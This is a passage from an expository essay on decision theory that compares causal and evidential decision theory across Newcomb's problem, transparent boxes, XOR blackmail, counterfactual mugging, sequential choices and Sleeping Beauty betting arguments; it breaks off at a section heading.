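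I think this is essentially the argument about the friend who can see into the box, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who has already rejected that one. The statistical predictor is more useful. It involves nothing mysterious, so evidentialists can't dismiss it as science fiction, and they still have to recommend taking one box.

### When CDT recommends one box

Neal doubts that a statistical method could predict nearly everyone's choice. He thinks a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate each participant's thoughts, and that the simulated participant would be conscious and unable to tell that they weren't the real one. Suppose a participant gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, and in either case wants the real participant to get the money. Taking one box loses $1,000 if they are real, but gains $1,000,000 if they are simulated, because it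 makes the predictor fill the opaque box. The expected gain is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends taking one box. If Neal is right, the intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is almost infallible doesn't favor EDT, because CDT also recommends it.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that CDT should recommend one box even without simulations. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and used to accept the standard excuse that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find this excuse self-pitying.

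Causal theorists usually draw Newcomb's problem as a diagram with arrows from the act and the prediction to the payout, and no arrow between the act and the prediction. Spohn adds the *decision*, the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, as a separate, earlier event that causes the act. Eells had already drawn such a diagram, in which an unknown common cause influences both the decision and the prediction, and used the tickle defence to recommend taking both boxes. Spohn suggests that the participant decided early, and that this decision is itself the common cause of the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box then causally raises the chance of getting the million, so CDT recommends it.

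Spohn supports this with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this, it is hard to form the intention tonight. But if you really decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking, which makes deciding to drink worth it. Spohn adds that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

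He doesn't think that evidence matters to decisions in general. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would still tell people to smoke. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused cancer.

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but participants in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that they may have been committed to one box all along and discover this when they deliberate, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that it conflicts with common sense, because people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. Neal's version of the problem gives participants plenty of time to do this after the boxes are full.

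Neal's objection seems right about people who are really undecided. The predictor may have detected a disposition in them, but they will decide too late to influence the prediction. Spohn's diagram fits people who had already made up their minds, but they have nothing left to decide when they see the boxes. The dispute is partly about which options to evaluate, since Spohn evaluates an earlier decision and Neal evaluates what the participant can do now. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different model, which adds non-causal knowledge to a causal network and also supports taking only one box.

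CDT's recommendation therefore depends on framing too. It changes with what the participant thinks the predictor responds to and when they think they decide, though not with the predictor's accuracy. EDT is less sensitive to these differences. Suppose a participant thinks they are 90% likely to get the million if they take one box and 10% likely if they take both. EDT recommends one box whether they explain these probabilities by their upbringing, by a decision made before the prediction or by causation backwards in time. CDT recommends both boxes on the first explanation and one on the other two.

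### When the evidence doesn't support exact credences

All of these calculations assume that participants have an exact credence wherever a formula needs one. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, think that evidence can be too unspecific to justify an exact credence. In an example of Adam Elga's, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to believe that there is some exact credence one ought to have that the next object will be toothpaste.

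Evidence can also justify an exact conditional credence without justifying an exact unconditional one. Scott Sturgeon imagines a box of colored balls, some with red spots. All we know about the numbers is that exactly three balls are blue and one of these has a red spot. If we draw a ball, we should be 1/3 confident that it has a red spot given that it is blue, but we have no basis for any exact unconditional credence that it has a red spot.

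Newcomb's problem may be similar. A record of 10,000 earlier predictions could justify exact credences that the opaque box is full given each choice. Participants would also need a credence about what they will choose to get an unconditional credence that the box is full, and it is doubtful that they should base their decision on that. CDT's formula needs the unconditional credence, unlike EDT's. This makes little difference here, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the credence is. Causal theorists can add a rule that an act is best if it is best on every credence that the evidence allows.

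The lack of an exact credence matters more in a case that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells call the Frustrater. An agent can take a red box, a blue box or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box. EDT recommends the envelope, because any box the agent takes is probably empty. CDT with exact credences never does, because the boxes always contain $100 in total, so the expected contents of at least one are worth $50 or more. But if the evidence allows a wide range of credences, neither box is better than the envelope on all of them, and causal theorists don't have to call the envelope irrational.

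EDT has a similar difficulty when the evidence doesn't settle the *conditional* credences. Suppose participants learn only that 99% of all predictions were correct. Because of the ambiguity Levi pointed out, some of the credences compatible with this evidence favor taking one box and others favor taking both. EDT then makes no recommendation until participants find out more or settle on one set of credences.

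Participants don't always need exact figures, though. By Jeffrey's threshold, it is enough to be sure that the two credences differ by more than 0.001.

In the impersonal variant, EDT also recommends one box across a wide range of credences about what the majority chooses. Neal assumes that participants think the two possible majorities equally likely, and one could object that people who know nothing about the population aren't justified in having a credence of exactly 0.5. But if they start out 90% confident that most people take one box, and R is 0.8, they should think the million about 97% likely if they take one box and 69% likely if they take both, so EDT still recommends one. It recommends both only if they are more than about 99.97% sure which choice the majority makes. If their evidence allows any credence from 0.1% to 99.9%, EDT recommends one box on all of them. If the large prize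 were only ten times the small one, the two conditional credences would have to differ by more than 0.1 for EDT to recommend one box, and it would recommend one box on some of these credences and both on others.

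## Should the agent judge its act from before or after what it has seen?

People can often foresee what they might learn before they have to choose, so they can either decide in advance how to respond to each possibility or look first and then decide. Usually both methods lead to the same act. But a follower of EDT who receives a certain blackmail letter will pay $1,000, even though the day before they would have preferred to be someone who refuses. The two framings give different answers because only the later one takes the letter's arrival as given. The person's desires and decision rule are the same in both, and they haven't miscalculated.

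### Acts and policies

*Updateful* EDT, the ordinary version, revises the agent's credences on everything the agent has observed and then compares acts. If o is the observation, the value of an act a is:

V(a, given o) = Σ P(S|a & o) × V(S & a & o), summed over all states S

*Updateless* EDT compares policies, using the credences the agent had before observing anything. A policy π assigns an act to each observation the agent might make, and its value is:

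V(π) = Σ P(S|π) × V(S & π), summed over all states S

Both lines use Jeffrey's formula, but with different credences and different options. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) define the two versions this way in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They argue that an agent must change both its credences and its options to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting. Switching from acts to policies isn't enough, because an agent that has already seen o and uses that fact to compare policies will normally just rank them by the act they assign to o.

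To see when the two versions agree, we can split a policy's value up by observation:

V(π) = Σ P(o|π) × V(o & π), summed over all observations o

Suppose that the policy is no evidence about what the agent will observe, so P(o|π) = P(o). Suppose also that once the agent has observed o, its plans for other observations give no further evidence about the outcome. The agent can then maximize each term of the sum separately, which is what updateful EDT does. Someone who hears a weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella meets both conditions. The two versions can recommend different acts only if at least one condition fails. In the standard Newcomb's problem, both recommend taking one box, because the participant observes nothing about the prediction before choosing.

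### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the participant would take only that box *on seeing it full*. It is right 99% of the time.

A participant who sees the million can be sure of $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Updateful EDT therefore recommends both, as CDT does. Updateless EDT compares four policies:

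| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. The first condition for agreement fails here, because how the participant would respond to a full box is strong evidence about whether they will see one. Someone who would respond by taking both boxes sees a full one only 1% of the time.

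The phrase "on seeing it full" prevents a contradiction. If the predictor had to predict how many boxes the participant will take, a participant with the last policy in the table would make every prediction wrong, so the predictor couldn't be 99% accurate. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating every accurate prediction as a prediction of the agent's policy, since any policy is then compatible with an accurate predictor.

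Two formal papers from 2023 disagree about what EDT recommends in this problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that it recommends taking both boxes, while Di Lavore and Román, in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, say that it still recommends taking one. The paper *Functional Decision Theory* also says that EDT recommends taking both.

The papers differ in what they condition on. Di Lavore and Román represent a decision problem as a network of random processes with constraints. In their program for the standard Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each start with even odds, and a constraint then requires them to match. The program computes the average payoff given each act, which is higher for taking one box. Their general method conditions on the act and the constraints, but apparently not on what the agent has seen. Making the boxes transparent therefore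 changes nothing, and they reach the second verdict by what they call the same reasoning. In effect, they compare taking one box whatever one sees with taking both whatever one sees, the two middle rows of the table.

MacDermott and colleagues use "EDT" for the updateful theory and give the updateless one a separate name, while Di Lavore and Román use "EDT" for a rule that evaluates acts from before the observation. Both groups apply their own definitions correctly. "EDT" usually means the updateful theory, since Jeffrey's formula uses the agent's current credences, and a participant looking at a million dollars is no longer uncertain whether it is there.

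Adding the observation to Di Lavore and Román's model wouldn't by itself produce the usual verdict. Their constraint guarantees that the prediction is correct, so a participant who saw a full box would assign zero probability to taking both, and the value of taking both would be undefined. Updateful EDT recommends taking both boxes only to a participant who thinks the predictor might have made a mistake.

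### XOR blackmail

With transparent boxes, CDT also tells the participant to take both, so the case doesn't count against EDT in particular. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised one that does. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

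Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor never errs. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000, so updateful EDT recommends paying.

Now consider the choice of policy beforehand, when her credence in termites is 0.1 and her policy is no evidence about them:

| | Termites (0.1) | No termites (0.9) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | −$100,900 |
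| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | −$100,000 |

Updateless EDT recommends refusing, which is better by $900, or in general by $1,000 times her credence that she has no termites. As with the transparent boxes, her response to the letter is evidence about whether she will get one. Among 1,000 such homeowners who would pay, 900 receive letters and all of them have sound houses, whereas among 1,000 who would refuse, 100 receive letters and all of them have termites. Each group has 100 infested houses, so their losses differ only by the $900,000 that the first group pays the predictor.

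CDT also refuses, because paying has no effect on termites. *Functional Decision Theory* concludes that a predictor can systematically extract money from followers of EDT by bringing them well-chosen good news. It adds that the tickle defence doesn't help. The letter's claim is just as true if the homeowner knows all her motives and is even sure that she will pay.

The case also works with an imperfect predictor. Suppose the predictor misjudges 5% of homeowners, whether or not they have termites. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about 0.6% if the homeowner pays and 68% if she refuses. Updateful EDT therefore still recommends paying by a wide margin, but judged before any letter arrives, the policy of refusing is $860 better in expectation.

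### When the policy costs more than the act

These cases make updateless EDT look attractive, but it also has drawbacks. In a variant called mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that will publish secrets damaging to both parties, and only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. Under both EDT and CDT, the victim should pay once the program is running. But someone with a policy of refusing is never blackmailed if the predictions are perfect.

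Suppose the blackmailer wrongly starts the program against 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is still the better policy when judged beforehand. Yet each victim in that 0.09% loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000, knowing exactly what is happening. *Functional Decision Theory* accepts this consequence for its own theory, on which agents choose the output of their decision procedure instead of a single act. Updateless EDT has the same consequence. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT could probably replace functional decision theory, since their recommendations rarely differ and updateless EDT needs only ordinary conditional credences. Functional decision theory also requires knowing what would be different if a procedure had a different output, and there is no established method for working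 this out.

The two viewpoints differ most in *counterfactual mugging*, a case due to Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

After tails, paying costs $100 and is not evidence of any benefit, so updateful EDT refuses. Before the toss, if the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The policy is not evidence about how the coin will land, so the first condition for agreement holds. The second fails because the response to tails affects what happens after heads. With transparent boxes, the updateless participant can expect to receive a million dollars, whereas someone who pays here knows that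 the reward would have come only if the coin had landed heads.

### Sequences of choices

Most agents make many choices in a row, with observations in between. An agent that follows EDT must then decide whether to treat only its next act as evidence, or its plans for later acts too. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) shows that both are natural extensions of EDT, and calls them *action-evidential* and *policy-evidential* decision theory. CDT has only one extension, because it treats acts as interventions. Intervening on a later act gives no evidence about the agent's hidden condition now, so planning the whole policy gives the same expectations as considering only the next act.

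Their main example uses a parasite that makes people fond of cats and infects half of the population. Seeing a doctor guarantees health but reduces utility by 4 units. Among people who don't see the doctor, all of the healthy but only 20% of the infected meet a kitten. Of those who meet one, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet it. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit, and untreated infection subtracts 10. Both versions of EDT advise against petting the kitten, because doing so would be evidence of infection, but they disagree about whether to see the doctor.

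Of every 1,000 people who stay away from the doctor, 500 are infected and 500 are healthy. Among the infected, 400 meet no kitten, 80 pet one and 20 leave one alone. Among the healthy, 100 pet the kitten and 400 leave it alone. An action-evidential agent at first conditions only on staying away, so it gives a probability of 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten. If it meets one, it will leave the kitten alone, and will then have a 20/420 chance of being infected. Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10 × 20/420) ≈ −4.3. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the agent goes.

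A policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on its plan to leave any kitten alone. That plan is a sign of health, so the agent thinks it is more likely to be healthy, even though it may never meet a kitten. On Everitt and colleagues' figures, staying away is then worth about −3.5, so the agent doesn't go.

This result depends on how the model treats people who meet no kitten. They still make a second choice, which has no effect, and the model assumes that half of them choose "no". Only 200 of these 400 people therefore count as having followed the plan. Adding the 20 infected and 400 healthy people who left a kitten alone gives 620 people, of whom 220 are infected, so staying away is worth −10 × 220/620, or about −3.5. If everyone who met no kitten counted, 420 of 820 people would be infected. Staying away would then be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the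 doctor too.

In the informal story, a plan to leave kittens alone is a sign of health even if no kitten appears, and neither calculation quite fits this. Suppose everyone has a fixed disposition towards kittens, and 20% of infected people and 80% of healthy people are disposed to leave them alone. Among people with this disposition, 20% are infected, so staying away is worth −2. To treat a policy as evidence, an agent needs to know what having the policy indicates even in situations where the agent never acts on it, and statistics about acts alone don't show this.

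A policy-evidential agent evaluates whole policies but still revises its credences after each observation, so the theory isn't updateless. Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the participant may look inside the opaque box before choosing. At 99% accuracy, the policy of looking and then taking one box regardless is worth $990,000 on the policy-evidential calculation. But after looking, the agent would prefer to take both boxes, so it can't rely on itself to follow this policy. It therefore chooses not to look and takes one box. The action-evidential agent does the same, and a CDT agent is indifferent between looking and not looking.

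### Paying for better news

An agent that avoids looking in the box is open to David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, because other theories also recommend taking one box, for reasons unrelated to news. They want a case in which the agent pays and gets nothing except a better opinion of its prospects. Paying not to look isn't their best example, because it also prevents a later choice that the agent already regrets.

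In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. While he waits, he sees a light in each of two rounds. Each light is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

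The exact probabilities in this version depend on disputed questions about self-locating belief, so Isaacs and Levinstein add a detail that avoids them. A second coin decides which round's light is bright and which is dim, so John never has the same experience twice. Say he sees a dim red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence in torture is 0.9. If he does pay, a dim light in the second round is more likely to be red:

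| | Dim light in round 1 is red | Dim light in round 2 is red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, John pays | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.945 |
| Heads, John pays | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.145 |

His credence in torture, given that he pays, is 0.945/(0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867, so paying lowers his credence by about 0.033. Even if he has to pay in both rounds, that reduction is worth the $2 as long as he would give more than about $61 to avoid being tortured, so EDT recommends paying.

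Paying does nothing to protect him. The kidnappers torture about 500 of every 1,000 prisoners, whether or not the prisoners pay. But red lights flash about 1,000 times among 1,000 prisoners who never pay, and about 1,090 times among 1,000 who do. Paying only makes red lights more common, so each one is a slightly weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that warns you of migraines to send you some false warnings too.

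Defenders of EDT often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Isaacs and Levinstein put the same question to EDT's defenders, because people who pay in John's case are tortured just as often as people who don't, and have less money. Isaacs and Levinstein also think the tickle defence fails more clearly here than in Newcomb's problem, because the evidence comes from John's choice itself and not from any desire behind it.

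The example is an objection only to updateful EDT. Before the first light, John's credence in torture is 0.5 whatever his policy is, so under updateless EDT he should keep his money.

### A fair coin and an unfair light

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells also argues that EDT makes people poorer. Wells accepts the two-boxers' reply that one-boxers are richer only because they find a full box, and concludes that when we judge decisions by their results, we should compare people who had an equal chance of success.

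In Wells's problem, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which gets you nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor foresees which you will do and sets a light. If the box contains the check and you will take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the invoice and you will buy it, the light is off. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

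If the predictor is perfect, the evidential values are:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light not seen | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

When the light is on, buying the box proves that it contains the check, since the light would otherwise be off. Taking it for free leaves a one in three chance that it contains the invoice. When the light is off, taking the box for free proves that it contains the invoice, and buying it leaves a one in three chance that it contains the check. So updateful EDT recommends buying the box whether the light is on or off, although taking it for free is $3,000 better for someone who hasn't seen the light. This resembles the reversal in the hospital's records, where the drug was better in each group of patients but looked worse overall.

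An evidentialist who foresees this pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same opportunities, but however the coin lands, the evidentialist ends up $2,000 poorer than the follower of CDT. Updateless EDT avoids this loss. No policy can influence the coin or be evidence about it, so the best policy is to look for free and never buy.

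### What evidentialists can reply

Ahmed answers the charge of managing the news by distinguishing several meanings it might have. On the definition he prefers, a theory is like an ostrich if it recommends changing your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because learning that you have taken it is not good news about anything else. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but think John's payment is foolish whatever we call it.

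Some evidentialists also require an act to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still seems best to an agent who is sure of choosing it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would plausibly stop John from paying. They reject the requirement because in some problems no act satisfies it. It also doesn't solve XOR blackmail, since a homeowner who is sure she will pay still prefers paying.

Isaacs and Levinstein themselves side with EDT's defenders against Wells. Citing Ahmed, they say that the evidentialist and the causalist face different decisions because they have different beliefs about what they will do after looking. They are partly right. A follower of CDT who was sure that they would buy the box after looking would also pay the $2,000 fee, since losing $1,000 on average is better than losing $2,000. But the evidentialist expects to buy because EDT will recommend it. The difference in beliefs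 explains why the evidentialist pays the fee, but it isn't an adequate defense of EDT, because following EDT is what makes the evidentialist's belief true.

An evidentialist can also deny that the two viewpoints conflict. Asking which policy would be the best news is different from asking which act would be the best news now that the letter is here. The options and the evidence differ, so the answers can too. On Hedden's account, an agent's options are the decisions it can make at that moment. If the homeowner can bind herself before the letter arrives, updateful EDT recommends that she bind herself to refusing. If she hasn't done so by the time it arrives, she can no longer choose yesterday's policy, and EDT recommends paying. Defenders of CDT need the same distinction, because an agent that follows CDT would pay to bind itself before facing the transparent boxes or the mechanical blackmailer.

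This reply seems right as a defence of EDT's consistency, but it doesn't show that the homeowner should pay. She can foresee that she will answer the later question in a way she now regrets, and she may have no way to bind herself. A supporter of the updateless theory will say she doesn't need one, because she can simply refuse when the letter comes. But a victim of mechanical blackmail who followed the same advice would give up a million dollars to save a thousand.

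The updateless theory must also specify how far back the agent should go. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the best policy when judged from before the toss, but not when judged from any time after the agent learns the result. If the coin landed before the agent was born, the agent never existed at a time before the toss. It can still judge the policy using credences that leave the result open, but it must then decide which of its other knowledge to set aside.

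## What changes when the agent may have copies?

Sometimes an agent can't tell which of several people it is, or which of several moments it is living through. If it expects the same choice in every case, EDT counts the consequences of all those choices. The agent may also give more credence to worlds that contain more of these people or moments. An agent that does both can count the same evidence twice and accept bets that lose money however things turn out. Some evidentialists conclude that the agent shouldn't update its credences before it applies EDT, while others keep updating and accept the losses.

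### Sleeping Beauty

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, illustrates the difference with John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford. He could read a book that gives Lingens's exact location and still not know the way out, because he doesn't know that he is Lingens.

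The standard puzzle about such beliefs is Sleeping Beauty, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

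*Halfers* say that Beauty, on waking, should assign heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
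| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Elga argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. The researchers don't need to toss the coin until Monday night, so if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. The two Monday columns should then have the same credence. The two tails columns should also have the same credence, because nothing she can observe distinguishes those days. So each of the three columns must have a credence of 1/3.

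David Lewis defended 1/2 and accepted the odd consequence that if Beauty conditions on its being Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Other halfers, sometimes called double halfers, keep it at 1/2, and Briggs formulates the halfer's rule this way.

The dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing, while *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends thirding. The latter uses the example of an outsider, Prince Probability, whose credence in heads falls to 1/3 when he meets Beauty awake. That is the right credence for a visitor who comes on a random day, since he might have found her asleep. Halfers can reply that this reasoning doesn't apply to Beauty, because she could never have found herself asleep.

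### Rules for counting observers

Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three general rules for updating on self-locating evidence. Each rule multiplies the agent's prior credence in a world w, P(w), by a weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Let n be the number of observers in w who have exactly the agent's evidence, counting one person at two times as two observers. Let m be the number of observers in the reference class, here the observers the agent might have found itself among.

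| Rule | Weighted credence in w | Beauty's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | P(w) × n | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling assumption, wider reference class | P(w) × n/m | depends on the class |
| Self-sampling assumption, minimal reference class | P(w) if n is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |

The *self-indication assumption* favors worlds in which more observers have the agent's evidence. The *self-sampling assumption* favors worlds in which a larger share of the reference class has that evidence. The minimal reference class contains only observers with exactly the agent's evidence, so that share is 1 in every world where anyone has the evidence, and the agent can rule out only worlds in which nobody does.

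With a wider class, Beauty's credence in heads depends on what else the class contains. If it contains all her wakings and nothing else, n/m is 1/1 after heads and 2/2 after tails, so her credence stays at 1/2. If it also contains 98 other moments in people's lives, the fractions are 1/99 and 2/100, and her credence falls to about 0.34.

The minimal reference class can make irrelevant details matter. Suppose the researchers show Beauty a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue sheet on the other, and toss a second coin to determine the order. If she sees red, she can rule out the possibility that the first coin landed heads and Monday's sheet was blue. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and only one includes heads, so her credence in heads drops to 1/3. The same happens if she sees blue. Briggs counts this instability against halfing. A reference class of all Beauty's wakings keeps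 her credence at 1/2, because red is all she sees in the remaining heads possibility but only half of what she sees in each tails possibility.

### Why halfers pair with EDT and thirders with CDT

How Beauty should bet depends on more than her credence in heads, because she bets once after heads and twice after tails. Suppose that at each waking she can accept a bet that wins $10 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT considers only the bet in front of her, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so she would accept it if the bookie added a penny. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that if she accepts now, she also accepts on any other day she wakes, since she has the same beliefs, desires and decision rule each time. For her the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −$5, so she refuses it.

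Christopher Hitchcock used this bet to build a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. On Sunday the bookie offers Beauty another bet, which wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. If she accepts every bet, she loses 15 − 10 = $5 after heads and 20 − 15 = $5 after tails. With a penny added to each bet, a halfer who follows CDT accepts them all. Hitchcock has the bookie sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty so that he can't exploit knowledge she lacks.

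Briggs found a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the bet at each waking loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT treats accepting at one waking as evidence that she accepts at both, so she counts $10 in winnings on tails. She therefore values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, and a penny is enough to persuade her to take it. She then loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

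The four possible Beauties differ in how heavily they weigh a dollar won or lost at each waking after heads against a dollar won or lost at each waking after tails:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Thirder | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |

If the researchers repeat the experiment, Beauty makes two bets after tails for every bet she makes after heads, so she maximizes her total winnings by weighting heads to tails 1 to 2. Thirders who follow CDT get this ratio from their credences, and halfers who follow EDT get it by counting both bets. Briggs proves that neither pairing is vulnerable to a Dutch book, provided that Beauty has the same evidence at each waking and that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin. Thirders who follow EDT double the weight of tails in their credences and again by counting both bets, so their ratio is 1 to 4.

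*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* argues that CDT is unsuitable for this problem, which would remove Hitchcock's objection to halfing. It says that a Beauty who follows CDT thinks she might make any choice on the other day. But she can be sure that her choices on the two days match and still deny that this is a reason to refuse the bet, just as a two-boxer can trust the predictor and still take both boxes.

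The pairings can give different recommendations when the payoff from one choice depends on the others. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) describes a game in which researchers wake Beauty three times and ask her to press left or right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she thinks that her other two choices are the same as each other, pressing right now adds $100 whether they are both left or both right. CDT therefore recommends pressing right, and she ends up with $100. EDT recommends pressing left, which gets her $200. The game has no coin toss, so halfers and thirders don't disagree here. Conitzer also proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes the total she could expect in advance if the payoffs from separate choices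 add up.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied the two pairings in a much wider range of problems. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues build on that work in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). They consider policies that may randomize, and call a policy an equilibrium if the agent never wants to depart from it when it is time to act. A policy that is best in advance is an equilibrium both for EDT with a generalized form of double halving and for CDT with a generalized form of thirding.

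An equilibrium need not be the best policy. In the three-waking game, the best policy is to press right with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. This policy is an equilibrium for CDT, but so is always pressing right, because someone who expects to press right on the other two days would lose by pressing left today. An EDT agent wouldn't settle for always pressing right, because it treats a change today as a change on all three days.

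CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem can also depend on self-locating beliefs, such as the participant's belief that they might be inside the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies generalizations of this idea.

### Betting a share of one's wealth

In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) objects that these Dutch books treat money as if it were utility. People with limited wealth shouldn't accept every bet with a positive expected value, because a run of losses could ruin them. Abramowitz's Beauty instead follows the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. Each time she wakes, she can bet any fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds.

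Before the experiment, she should plan to maximize ½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b), because she loses one bet after heads and wins two after tails. When she wakes, a thirder maximizes ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), which is the same expression multiplied by 2/3. Both are highest at b = 1/3, so a thirder has no reason to change her plan when she wakes. Abramowitz proves that she is also safe from Dutch books if she accepts only bets that increase her growth rate.

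A halfer can accept bets that together lose her money whichever way the coin lands. Suppose a Sunday bet multiplies her wealth by 2 on tails and 0.66 on heads, and a bet at each waking multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and 0.67 on tails. She accepts both, because 2 × 0.66 and 1.5 × 0.67 are each greater than 1. After heads she has 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.99 of her original wealth, and after tails she has 2 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.9.

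Abramowitz takes this to count against halfers in general, but this halfer evaluates each waking bet separately, as CDT does. A halfer who follows EDT would take into account that tails multiplies her wealth by 0.67 twice. She would refuse the waking bet, because 1.5 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.67, which is less than 1. A thirder who follows EDT would maximize ⅓ log(1 − b) + 4/3 log(1 + b), so she would bet 60% of her wealth instead of a third. Briggs's pairings therefore still hold when Beauty maximizes growth.

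### The calculator bet

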